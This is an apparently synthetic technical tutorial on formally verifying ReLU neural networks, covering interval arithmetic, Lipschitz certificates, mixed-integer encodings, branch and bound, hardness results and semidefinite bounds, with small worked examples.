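# Reduced-order models for verifying ReLU networks with hundreds of units

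## The robustness question and the bounds that answer it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output has some property for every input in a set. The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the predicted class. For example, a network that classifies an image of a handwritten digit as a 2 should still do so after any sufficiently small change to the pixels. Many trained networks fail this test. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, describes changes that are too faint to see on a display but flip the predicted class. Researchers call the changed inputs adversarial examples. An attack program that searches for adversarial examples can show that a network isn't robust by finding one, but if it finds none, a better search might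 still succeed.

A proof has no such gap, but the computation it needs grows quickly as a network gains units. One way to reduce this computation is to run the proof on a reduced-order model, a smaller network whose outputs provably match the original's, or stay within a known distance of them, on the inputs in question.

### A ReLU network, layer by layer

A feedforward network sends its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. In a ReLU network (the name is short for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, z). With K hidden layers:

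```
x_0  = x
z_k  = W_k x_(k-1) + b_k,     x_k = max(0, z_k)     for k = 1, ..., K
F(x) = W_(K+1) x_K + b_(K+1)
```

Each entry of z_k is the pre-activation of one ReLU unit. A unit is active when its pre-activation is positive, which it outputs unchanged, and inactive when its pre-activation is negative, in which case it outputs zero. If the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and its minimum over a box is easy to find. Finding the minimum is hard only because units can switch between active and inactive as the input varies over the box.

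A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Let y be the class it picks at a target input x0. The input set is a small region around x0, either a ball (every input within distance ε of x0) or a box (every input whose coordinates stay within given limits). The margin of y over a rival class j is F_y(x) − F_j(x). In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) derives robustness from the condition that every such margin stays positive throughout the ball.

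A margin is the difference of two outputs, so adding one linear step to the network makes the margin its single output, f. The network is robust against one rival class if and only if the minimum of f over the input set is above zero. This does not establish that y is the right class. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong at x0 can be robustly wrong all around it.

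### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, u1 and u2, each anywhere in [0, 1], and four ReLU units in one hidden layer:

- h1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(u1 − u2 − 2)
- h3 = ReLU(u1 − 0.5)
- h4 = ReLU(u1 + 0.1u2 − 0.55)

The output is f = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4, and the property to prove is that f > 0 everywhere in the box.

It is true. The pre-activation of h2 never exceeds −1, so h2 is always zero. The pre-activation of h1 never falls below 1, so h1 equals u1 + u2 + 1. Increasing u2 raises h1 by the same amount and lowers f through h4 by at most a tenth of that, so the minimum must lie on the edge where u2 = 0. Along that edge, f equals 1 + u1 until u1 reaches 0.5, stays at 1.5 until u1 reaches 0.55, and then falls as 2.05 − u1 to 1.05 at the corner (1, 0). The true minimum is therefore 1.0, at (0, 0).

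This worked because there were only two units and two inputs. With hundreds of units, the number of active/inactive combinations that an exact search may have to check doubles with each unit that can switch. Most practical methods compute only a lower bound on the minimum.

### Sound, complete, tight

A verifier takes a network, an input set and a property, and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) calls a verifier sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine. For safety, it matters most that a sound verifier never declares a false property proven. A verifier is complete if, for any network, it reaches a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

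Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Murray calls such a certifier vacuous. The usefulness of an incomplete method depends on how close its lower bound comes to the true minimum. The gap between the bound and the minimum is the method's conservatism, and a bound is tight when this gap is small.

Most verifiers' soundness guarantees also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. Murray took a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness and searched for inputs that it certified as robust even though the rounded network changed its answer nearby. The search found such inputs, but for normally trained networks only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice.

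Murray then tampered with a digit classifier by adding a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it at the output, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of those the search found an image within that radius that the rounded network classified differently. Real-number proofs therefore seem safe enough for ordinary networks at ordinary radii, but not for networks whose weights an adversary chose.

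### Bounding every unit with intervals

Interval arithmetic is the way to get a lower bound with the least computation. It starts from a known interval for each input to a layer. A unit's smallest possible pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias, with each input at the lower end of its interval if its weight is positive and at the upper end if its weight is negative. Swapping the ends gives the largest. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses an equivalent form with centres and radii. The layer maps the centre c of the box to Wc + b and the vector of radii r to |W|r, where W is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector, and |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Because max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, ReLU then maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

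For h4 the centre of the box, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.55 = 0, and the radius is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Treating all four units the same way produces this:

| Unit | Pre-activation | Range over the box | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | u1 + u2 + 1 | [1, 3] | always active |
| h2 | u1 − u2 − 2 | [−3, −1] | always inactive |
| h3 | u1 − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | unstable |
| h4 | u1 + 0.1u2 − 0.55 | [−0.55, 0.55] | unstable |

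The last column follows from the signs of l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive; both kinds are stable. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable. Stable units add no switching. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) drops the always-inactive units from its equations and replaces each always-active unit with a linear equation.

When the input set is a Euclidean ball of radius ε instead of a box, a first-layer unit's pre-activation ranges over its value at the centre plus or minus ε times the length of the unit's row of weights. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) use this range to sort the units of single-layer networks in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*.

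In the first layer these ranges are exact. In deeper layers they widen because the input intervals don't capture which values can occur together, and *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) notes that the bounds can get fairly conservative there. The sorting may therefore label a unit unstable even though it never switches, but it never labels a switching unit stable.

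Now push the intervals through the output layer of the example. The smallest h1 is 1, h2 is 0, the largest h3 is 0.5 and the largest h4 is 0.55, so f is at least 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05. On a number line (not to scale):

```
   -0.05          0                             1.0
-----|------------|------------------------------|-----> f
 interval     threshold                        true
   bound                                      minimum
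```

The bound is correct, since f is never below −0.05. But the bound is below zero and the true minimum is above it, so the bound alone doesn't show whether f ever drops to zero or below. If the true minimum were −0.02, the interval calculation could still return −0.05. A verifier using only this bound therefore has to answer "unknown", even though the property holds by a margin of a full unit.

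The slack comes from combining worst cases that cannot happen together. The unit h1 equals 1 only at (0, 0), where u1 is 0, while h3 equals 0.5 only when u1 is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it loses their shared dependence on u1. Splitting the box in two at u1 = 0.5 recovers some of that dependence and gives lower bounds of 0.95 on the left half and 0.45 on the right, which proves the property. Boetius and colleagues describe how repeating such splits until every piece is settled can make an incomplete method complete, though the number of pieces grows.

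### The Lipschitz certificate

A different kind of bound starts from the value of f at the centre of the input set and asks how far it could fall on the way to the boundary. The local Lipschitz constant L of f is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the input set. If every point of the set is within distance r of the centre x0, then for every x in the set

```
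f(x) ≥ f(x0) − L·|x − x0| ≥ f(x0) − L·r
```

and f is positive throughout whenever f(x0) is greater than L·r. That is the whole certificate: margin at the centre, minus L times the radius. Once L is known, checking another input against it takes one evaluation of the network (provided L covers that input's neighbourhood too).

Sometimes L describes the full vector of class scores instead of a single margin. The difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much as the vector does in Euclidean distance, so the test becomes margin greater than √2·L·r. Ebihara and colleagues use the √2 version, but their "local Lipschitz constant" is the largest distance the output moves from its value at the centre, rather than a ratio. This distance already includes the radius and never exceeds L·r.

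For the four-unit network L takes a minute by hand. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that L equals the largest size of the gradient over the set, with suitable care at the kinks. The gradient here depends only on which of h3 and h4 are active:

- neither: (1, 1), with length √2, about 1.41
- h3 only: (0, 1), with length 1
- h4 only: (0, 0.9), with length 0.9
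- both: (−1, 0.9), with length about 1.35

So L = √2. At the centre (0.5, 0.5) the output is 2, and the corners of the box are √0.5 ≈ 0.71 away. The certificate gives 2 − √2 × √0.5 = 1.0, which is the true minimum.

That is partly luck, because the steepest way down from the centre runs straight into the corner (0, 0) and no unit switches on the way. It also relied on having the true L. A popular shortcut instead multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers, using the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix. For this network the factors are about 2.001 and 2, so the product is about 4.00, nearly three times the true L. The certificate then gives 2 − 4.00 × 0.71, or about −0.83, which is worse than the interval bound.

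Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, say the product rule gives trivial bounds, and Brau and colleagues call it overly pessimistic for networks trained in the usual way. Other methods, notably semidefinite programs (a class of convex optimisation problem), give better estimates of L, but the computation they need rises steeply with the number of units.

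### Where "reduced-order" comes from

Having fewer units would reduce that computation, and the vocabulary for this kind of reduction comes from control engineering. In that field, the order of a model is the number of state variables it tracks, which are the quantities whose present values determine how the system will evolve. A detailed model of a flexible structure may have thousands. Designing a controller around all of them is impractical, so engineers build a reduced-order model, which has far fewer states but produces outputs close to those of the full model when given the same inputs. The better techniques provide a proven limit on the difference between the two models' outputs.

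*Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (Drummond, Turner and Duncan, 2021) extended the term to neural networks. A feedforward network has no state that evolves in time, so "order" refers to its number of hidden units. The trained network is the full-order network, and a network with fewer units that approximates it is the reduced-order one. Drummond and colleagues wanted to fit networks onto phones and other small devices. Engineers already used pruning for this, which deletes the weights that contribute least, but pruning alone doesn't guarantee worst-case behaviour. Drummond and colleagues instead choose the small network's weights to minimise a bound on its largest deviation from the full network over the input set.

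Verification depends on that worst-case bound. Suppose g is a smaller network and |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for every x in the input set. Then the minimum of f is at least the minimum of g minus e, so a proof that g stays above e also proves that f stays above zero. Agreement between the networks on average, or on every test image, does not justify this inference. In the best case e is zero, as in the reduced models of Ebihara and colleagues, which equal the original network in a ball around the target input but may differ from it outside that ball.

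Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, use a looser condition. They fix a set of unsafe outputs, which in the four-unit example would be every value of f at or below zero, and require only that if the reduced network's outputs avoid that set, the original's do too. If the reduced network reaches an unsafe output, the original may still be safe, so a suspected counterexample is confirmed only if the original network's output for that input is also unsafe.

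## Why exact verification becomes harder as ReLU units are added

How much computation a reduced-order model saves in an exact proof depends on how exact verifiers handle the units that can switch.

### Activation patterns

An activation pattern records which ReLU units are active and which are inactive. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, because each unit contributes one linear inequality, requiring its pre-activation to be at least zero if the unit is active and at most zero if it is inactive. With the pattern fixed, minimising f is a linear program (a linear function minimised subject to linear inequalities), which solvers can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But n units have 2^n possible patterns, so f can have up to 2^n linear pieces.

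For the four-unit network that would be 16 patterns. Because h1 and h2 are stable over the box, only 4 remain, and all 4 occur somewhere:

| Active among h3 and h4 | f on that region | Lowest value there | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 1 + u1 + u2 | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| h3 only | 1.5 + u2 | 1.5 | u2 = 0, u1 from 0.5 to 0.55 |
| h4 only | 1.55 + 0.9u2 | 2.0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| both | 2.05 − u1 + 0.9u2 | 1.05 | (1, 0) |

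The smallest value, 1.0, is the true minimum, so four linear programs verify this network exactly. With 40 unstable units, the same procedure might need 2^40 linear programs, about a trillion.

### One binary variable per unstable unit

Practical exact verifiers don't list the patterns one by one. Many of them hand the problem to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Suppose a unit has pre-activation z, with l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u, and output a. A binary variable q records its state:

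```
a ≥ z        a ≤ z − l·(1 − q)
a ≥ 0        a ≤ u·q                 q = 0 or 1
```

If q = 1, the top row gives a = z, and since a ≥ 0, z is at least zero and the unit is active. If q = 0, the bottom row gives a = 0, and since a ≥ z, z is at most zero. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an equivalent encoding and note that it needs finite bounds on every unit, which in general exist only if the input set is bounded. A box is bounded, so interval arithmetic can compute l and u.

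Stable units need no binary variable. In the example, h1 is encoded as a = z and h2 as a = 0, so only h3 and h4 need binary variables, one each.

### The linear relaxation

Dropping the requirement that q be a whole number turns the encoding into an ordinary linear program. If q may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, eliminating it leaves

```
a ≥ 0,     a ≥ z,     a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

The graph of ReLU between l and u is two straight segments that meet at the origin. The points that satisfy these inequalities form the triangle between that graph and the chord joining its ends. Every true pair (z, a) lies in the triangle, so the relaxed minimum is a sound lower bound on the true minimum.

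The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where ReLU gives 0 but the relaxation allows a to be as large as −l·u/(u − l). For a range of [−0.1, 1], that is about 0.09. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026), a paper on reducing the number of binary variables, gives a common variant that replaces both bounds with one constant, the larger of |l| and |u|. The variant has the same whole-number solutions, but its relaxation would allow 0.5 at z = 0 for the same range, so careful bounds matter even before any search begins.

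For the four-unit network the chords are h3 ≤ 0.5u1 and h4 ≤ 0.5u1 + 0.05u2. Since f subtracts h3 and h4, it is smallest when they are as large as the relaxation allows:

```
f ≥ 1 + u1 + u2 − 0.5u1 − (0.5u1 + 0.05u2) = 1 + 0.95u2 ≥ 1.0
```

A single linear program therefore gives the true minimum, whereas interval arithmetic gave −0.05. Part of the improvement comes from keeping the shared dependence on u1, which cancels here. The rest comes from the minus signs on the two unstable units, which make f concave. The graph of a concave function never falls below the straight line segment between two of its points, so the function takes its minimum over a box at a corner. The relaxation is exact at the corner (0, 0), because both chords touch the ReLU graph there, and it is no lower anywhere else in the box.

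Concavity doesn't guarantee this. Keep the same box and take a network with two units:

```
s = 1.2 − p1 − p2,     p1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1),     p2 = ReLU(u1 − u2)
```

This one is concave too. Its value is 1.2 at the two corners with u1 = 0 and 0.2 at the two corners with u1 = 1, so the true minimum is 0.2. Both pre-activations range over [−1, 1], and the chords are (u1 + u2)/2 for p1 and (u1 − u2 + 1)/2 for p2. The chords add up to u1 + 0.5, which is 1.5 along the edge u1 = 1, where the two outputs always sum to exactly 1. The relaxed minimum is therefore 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the relaxation fails to prove that s is positive.

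This can happen in many more places in a larger network, since every unstable unit adds its own triangle. Depth makes it worse because interval ranges are too wide beyond the first layer. The triangles there are therefore taller than necessary, and the excess carries over to the next layer.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxation returns a bound below zero, the verifier can pick an unstable unit and treat its active and inactive cases separately. Each case adds one inequality to the linear program and removes one triangle. A case whose bound is above zero needs no further work, and the verifier splits the others again. This procedure is called branch and bound. On the two-unit network, splitting p1 first, it goes like this:

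```
                  nothing fixed: s ≥ −0.3
                 /                       \
    p1 inactive: s ≥ 0.2          p1 active: s ≥ −0.3
          (proven)                 /               \
                        p2 inactive: s ≥ 0.2   p2 active: s ≥ 0.2
                              (proven)              (proven)
```

The verifier closes the case "p1 inactive" before fixing p2, which is called pruning. Pruning doesn't help with two units, because the tree takes five linear programs and listing the patterns takes four. But with 40 unstable units, closing a case after 10 splits removes the need to check 2^30 patterns, roughly a billion.

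Xu and colleagues describe the version that computes the minimum of f, which prunes any case whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far. A robustness proof can use zero as the threshold instead, and the search can stop as soon as it finds an input with f ≤ 0, because that input is a counterexample. Once every unit is fixed, the linear program is exact, so the search always finishes and the method is complete, but it may have to visit most of the activation patterns first.

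Mixed-integer solvers run the same kind of search over the variables q, and Xu and colleagues group verifiers based on logical satisfiability with those that split every unstable unit. Splitting the input box can also fix a unit's state. In the four-unit network, the cut at u1 = 0.5 that made the interval bound tight enough also fixed the state of h3 on each side.

### Why the worst case is probably unavoidable

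A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential growth for all networks, because verification is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The standard proof starts from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one input x_i in [0, 1] per variable, one hidden layer and one output:

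```
y = Σ_i [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)]  −  Σ_j ReLU(1 − t_j)
```

Here t_j adds the three entries of clause j, counting x_i for a plain variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one. The bracket equals the distance of x_i from ½, so its maximum is ½, reached only when x_i is 0 or 1. When every input is 0 or 1, the term for clause j is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The output therefore reaches n/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Proving y < n/2 over the whole box means proving that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

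Sälzer and Lange use the example formula (X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3). With four variables and three clauses, it needs 2·4 + 3 = 11 ReLU units. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfies all three clauses and gives y = 2, which is n/2. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses the same type of construction, but with one output to test each input and another for the formula.

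Katz and colleagues, who built an early exact verifier called Reluplex, claimed this result in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found errors in the proof. The component that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. The proof also put no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, so checking one might not be quick. The repaired proof relies on checking an activation pattern instead, because solving one linear program shows whether the pattern contains a counterexample.

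If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, exact verification takes polynomial time however many inputs and weights the network has, because there is only a fixed number of activation patterns to try. Severely restricting other parts of the network does not remove the hardness. Sälzer and Lange show that it remains even when every weight and bias must be either zero, a single negative value or a single positive value.

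### Few inputs help, up to a point

The networks in the 3-SAT proof have as many inputs as the formula has variables. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, a paper aimed at networks that act as controllers, proves that if the number of inputs is fixed, the time needed to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially in the number of units.

With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 100 units, at most 5,051 of the roughly 10^30 conceivable on/off patterns can therefore occur. The verifier also has to find the patterns that occur without testing all the others, and known algorithms for enumerating the pieces do this efficiently.

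*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the count to deeper networks. The second layer's pre-activations are linear within each piece that the first layer produces, so the second layer's units cut each piece the way the first layer's units cut the input space. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units per layer, the verifier can enumerate every piece and solve linear programs on each in time n^(h·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network's description. For two inputs, a second layer of 100 units raises the maximum number of pieces from 5,051 to about 25.5 million.

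This is polynomial in n only while h and d stay fixed, and the exponent soon becomes too large to be practical. A standard handwritten-digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. In 784 dimensions, 100 units can produce all 2^100 patterns, so for images the geometry does not usefully reduce the number of patterns to check.

Froese and colleagues also prove that the dependence on d is close to the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used conjecture holds that 3-SAT has no algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of variables. Their proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and asks whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all linked to one another. They build a network with k inputs and one hidden layer as follows:

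- Each node gets a number, chosen so that all sums of two such numbers differ.
- Each input has a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of every node of its colour.
- Each pair of inputs has a narrow ridge of height 1 wherever their sum matches a link in the graph.

The spikes and ridges can all reach height 1 together only if the graph contains the k linked nodes. If it does, the largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2; otherwise, it is at least 1 lower. A verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than d would therefore solve this graph problem faster than the hypothesis allows. Froese and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for computing Lipschitz constants exactly, so a Lipschitz certificate avoids the problem only if an upper bound on L is enough.

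### Narrow layers don't help by themselves

Having few inputs helps at fixed depth, but when depth is unlimited, verification can be hard even with one input and few units per layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for networks with a single input in [0, 1] and four units per layer, deciding whether some input produces a given kind of output is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP). With one unit per layer, the problem takes polynomial time because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, with few changes of slope. The cases of two and three units per layer remain open, although three are enough for hardness if the input must come from a particular discrete set.

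The 3-SAT proof above uses one input for each variable, so it cannot work here. Bournez and colleagues encode the whole assignment as one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Using only these digits leaves gaps between the valid numbers. A ReLU network needs those gaps to extract one digit at a time because its output is continuous. A repeated block two units wide outputs zero only near valid numbers, so it detects inputs that encode no assignment. Later layers extract the digits and check the clauses in turn, and the depth grows polynomially with the formula's size.

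Bournez and colleagues show that approximating the smallest output is also NP-hard at width four when the permitted error is below a certain constant. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast method can guarantee a lower bound that close to the minimum for all such networks. Reducing a network by narrowing its layers is therefore not enough to avoid this hardness if the network stays deep. The polynomial-time case that Sälzer and Lange identify requires a limit on the total number of ReLU units.

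### When a unit needs no binary variable

The encoding above uses one binary variable for every unstable unit. Xu and colleagues show that fewer are sometimes enough. They rewrite ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2, so that each unstable unit contributes an absolute value, and then look at where that absolute value appears.

Suppose a verifier is minimising an expression that contains +|z|. It can replace |z| with a new variable v and require only v ≥ z and v ≥ −z. Minimising pushes v down until it equals |z|, so the answer is exact without a binary variable. If the expression contains −|z|, minimising pushes v up instead, and only a binary variable can keep it equal to |z|. For maximisation, the two cases are reversed. Binary variables can be avoided this way only in the last hidden layer, because absolute values from earlier layers enter through equality constraints, which need a binary variable whatever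 the sign.

In the four-unit network, both unstable units enter f with a minus sign, so minimising f needs both binary variables and maximising f needs none. Computing both bounds takes two binaries instead of four, the 50% reduction that Xu and colleagues report for the last hidden layer. But a robustness proof needs only the minimum, and the reformulation doesn't shorten that computation for this network.

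It is more useful inside verifiers that compute exact values of l and u for every unit before attempting the final proof. For each unit, these verifiers solve a minimisation and a maximisation, treating the layer that feeds the unit as the last hidden layer.

Xu and colleagues compared the two encodings on ten image classifiers, using 100 images for each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The new encoding cut the average time by 10.0% to 34.4% when images that reached the limit were excluded, and by 1.8% to 23.5% when they were counted as taking 2,000 seconds. On the largest network, with nine layers of 200 units, the number of images that reached the limit fell only from 79 to 78. On seven difficult cases from a smaller network, with the limit raised to 20,000 seconds each, the new encoding was 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast.

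They also claim that no complete encoding can use fewer binaries unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. This claim is about networks in general, and a particular network may need fewer. The four-unit network needs none, because its relaxation reached the true minimum without them.

### What drives the cost in practice

The same experiments suggest that better bounding can matter more than a leaner encoding. Xu and colleagues also tested a staged verifier. It first tries to prove the property from linear bounds alone, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if both attempts fail. These are the images out of 100 that ran out of time:

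| Network | Standard encoding | New encoding | Staged, standard encoding | Staged, new encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 layers of 50 units | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 6 layers of 100 units | 38 | 36 | 17 | 17 |
| 9 layers of 200 units | 79 | 78 | 26 | 25 |

On the largest network, staging settled 53 more images, and the new encoding settled one more. The gap is much smaller on the 250-unit network, so the ratio varies between networks. These results are consistent with how branch and bound works, since the number of unstable units limits how many cases a search could visit, and the quality of the bounds determines how many it has to visit.

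The number of units alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A network with thousands of units is easy to verify if all but a handful are stable over the input set. The standard encoding still failed on 19 images for the 250-unit network, even though each normalised pixel could change by at most 0.018. Enlarging the input set makes more units unstable and widens the ranges of those that already were, so the number of possible cases grows and the bounds become less effective for pruning them. Having few inputs can limit the number of cases, but image classifiers have many.

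The triangle relaxation treats each unit separately given its pre-activation, so it allowed p1 and p2 to sum to 1.5 when their true sum was 1. A tighter relaxation that relates the units to one another can remove some of that slack, but it takes longer to solve, and a branch-and-bound search has to solve it again for every case.

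## Semidefinite bounds: how tight they are and what they cost

A semidefinite program can relate ReLU units to one another because it can use products of variables. Relating every pair of units takes a number of unknowns that grows with the square of the number of units.

### ReLU as three relations

Write z for a unit's pre-activation and y for its output. Then y = ReLU(z) if and only if

```
y ≥ 0,     y ≥ z,     y·(y − z) = 0
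```

The equation requires y = 0 or y = z. If z is positive, y ≥ z rules out y = 0. If z is negative, y ≥ 0 rules out y = z. If z = 0, the two values are the same.

These relations contain no maximum and no binary variable, but the equation isn't convex. The pairs (z, y) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. A convex program therefore can't impose the equation directly and must relax it.

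### Turning relations into a bound

The usual way is to multiply each known relation by a number, its multiplier, and add up the results. A network with one input u in [−1, 2] and two units is enough to show this in full:

```
d = y1 − y2,     y1 = ReLU(u),     y2 = ReLU(u − 1)
```

The output d is 0 up to u = 0, rises to 1 at u = 1 and stays there, so its maximum is 1. The following identity, with coefficients rounded to two decimals, proves an upper bound on d:

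```
1.37 − d  =  0.36·y2 + 0.64·(y2 − (u − 1))
           + 0.58·y1·(u − y1)
           + 0.14·(u + 1)·(2 − u)
           + (0.66 + 0.38u − 0.76·y1)²
```

The two terms in y2 can't be negative, because y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ u − 1. The term y1·(u − y1) is zero, by the equation for y1. The product (u + 1)·(2 − u) is nonnegative because u lies between −1 and 2, and the last term is a square. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, so d ≤ 1.37.

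The multipliers here are 0.36, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.14. Multipliers on inequalities must be nonnegative, but those on equations can have either sign.

Finding the multipliers that give the smallest bound is a semidefinite program. Subtracting the weighted relations from "bound minus d" must leave a sum of squares. Any quadratic expression in u, y1 and y2 equals vᵀMv, where v = (1, u, y1, y2) and M is a symmetric matrix. The expression is a sum of squares exactly when M is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The entries of M depend linearly on the multipliers and the bound. A semidefinite program minimises a linear function under constraints of this type, and solvers can find the minimum to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. With these relations, the best possible bound on d is (1 + √3)/2, or about 1.37.

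### Why coupling two units tightens the bound

The value 1.37 is too high because every relation in the proof concerns a single unit. But y1 and y2 come from the same function, applied to u and to u − 1. ReLU never decreases, and it never rises faster than its input, so the gap between two outputs lies between zero and the gap between the two pre-activations:

```
(y1 − y2)·((z1 − z2) − (y1 − y2)) ≥ 0
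```

In the example z1 − z2 is always 1, so the relation becomes d·(1 − d) ≥ 0. Now the proof fits on one line:

```
1 − d  =  d·(1 − d) + (1 − d)²
```

So d ≤ 1, which is exact. One coupled relation, with multiplier 1, has replaced all the separate ones.

### Lipschitz bounds compare two inputs

Both proofs concern the value of d at a single input. A Lipschitz constant involves two inputs, so bounding it requires relations that hold for differences. If Δ denotes the change in a quantity between two inputs, every unit satisfies Δy·(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0, because the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1.

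LipSDP, the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues, is built on this relation. For a network F with one hidden layer, it gives each unit i a multiplier t_i ≥ 0 and minimises L subject to

```
|ΔF|² + 2·Σ_i t_i·Δy_i·(Δz_i − Δy_i)  ≤  L²·|Δx|²      for all Δx and Δy
```

The sum is never negative for the real network, so |ΔF| ≤ L·|Δx|. Both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δy, so this is another matrix constraint. For deeper networks, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the corresponding matrix, in which each layer's block is coupled only to the blocks of adjacent layers.

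For the four-unit network of the first section, setting all four multipliers to 2.005 already proves L ≤ 2.005. That is half of what the product of layer norms gave, and it is enough to prove the property:

| Source of L | L | Lower bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 4.00 | −0.83 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 2.00 | 0.58 |
| Exact local constant | 1.41 | 1.0 |

Better multipliers would hardly lower the bound. LipSDP uses differences, in which the biases cancel, so its bound has to hold for every choice of biases. With other biases, h3 and h4 would be the only active units at some inputs. The gradient there is (−2, −0.1), with length 2.0025, so no multipliers can give a bound below 2.0025. The bound ignores the input set for the same reason. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) accordingly describes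 LipSDP as a method for the global Lipschitz constant.

### The coupling that turned out to be wrong

Since coupling made the bound on d exact, it is natural to try it on differences too. Fazlyab and colleagues did so in 2019. The version of LipSDP that they presented as the most accurate, LipSDP-Network, has an extra multiplier for every pair of hidden units. It amounts to assuming that

```
(Δy1 − Δy2)·((Δz1 − Δz2) − (Δy1 − Δy2)) ≥ 0
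```

This is false, and the earlier d is a counterexample. When u goes from 0 to 1, both pre-activations rise by 1, but y1 rises by 1 and y2 stays at zero, so the left-hand side is 1·(0 − 1) = −1.

The error can make the final bound wrong by any factor. In the example, Δz1 and Δz2 are always equal, so the assumed relation reduces to −(Δd)² ≥ 0, which holds only if d is constant. The program therefore returns L = 0, although d rises from 0 to 1. A verifier that used such a value could certify a network that isn't robust.

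*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) explains what went wrong. The two units apply the same function to their pre-activations, but the change in a unit's output depends on its starting pre-activation as well as on the change in pre-activation, Δz. The function from Δz to output change therefore differs between the units, so an argument that assumes both apply the same function doesn't cover these changes.

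The version with one multiplier per unit is unaffected, and *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) derives its estimate from the slope limits alone. But the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still repeats the mistake, stating LipSDP with the multiplier set from the 2019 lemma. Anyone implementing the method from such a description should use a diagonal multiplier matrix.

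### Couplings that are valid for differences

Some coupled relations do hold for differences. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, prove this one for any two units:

```
(Δz1 − Δz2)² + 2·Δy1·Δy2 ≥ 0
```

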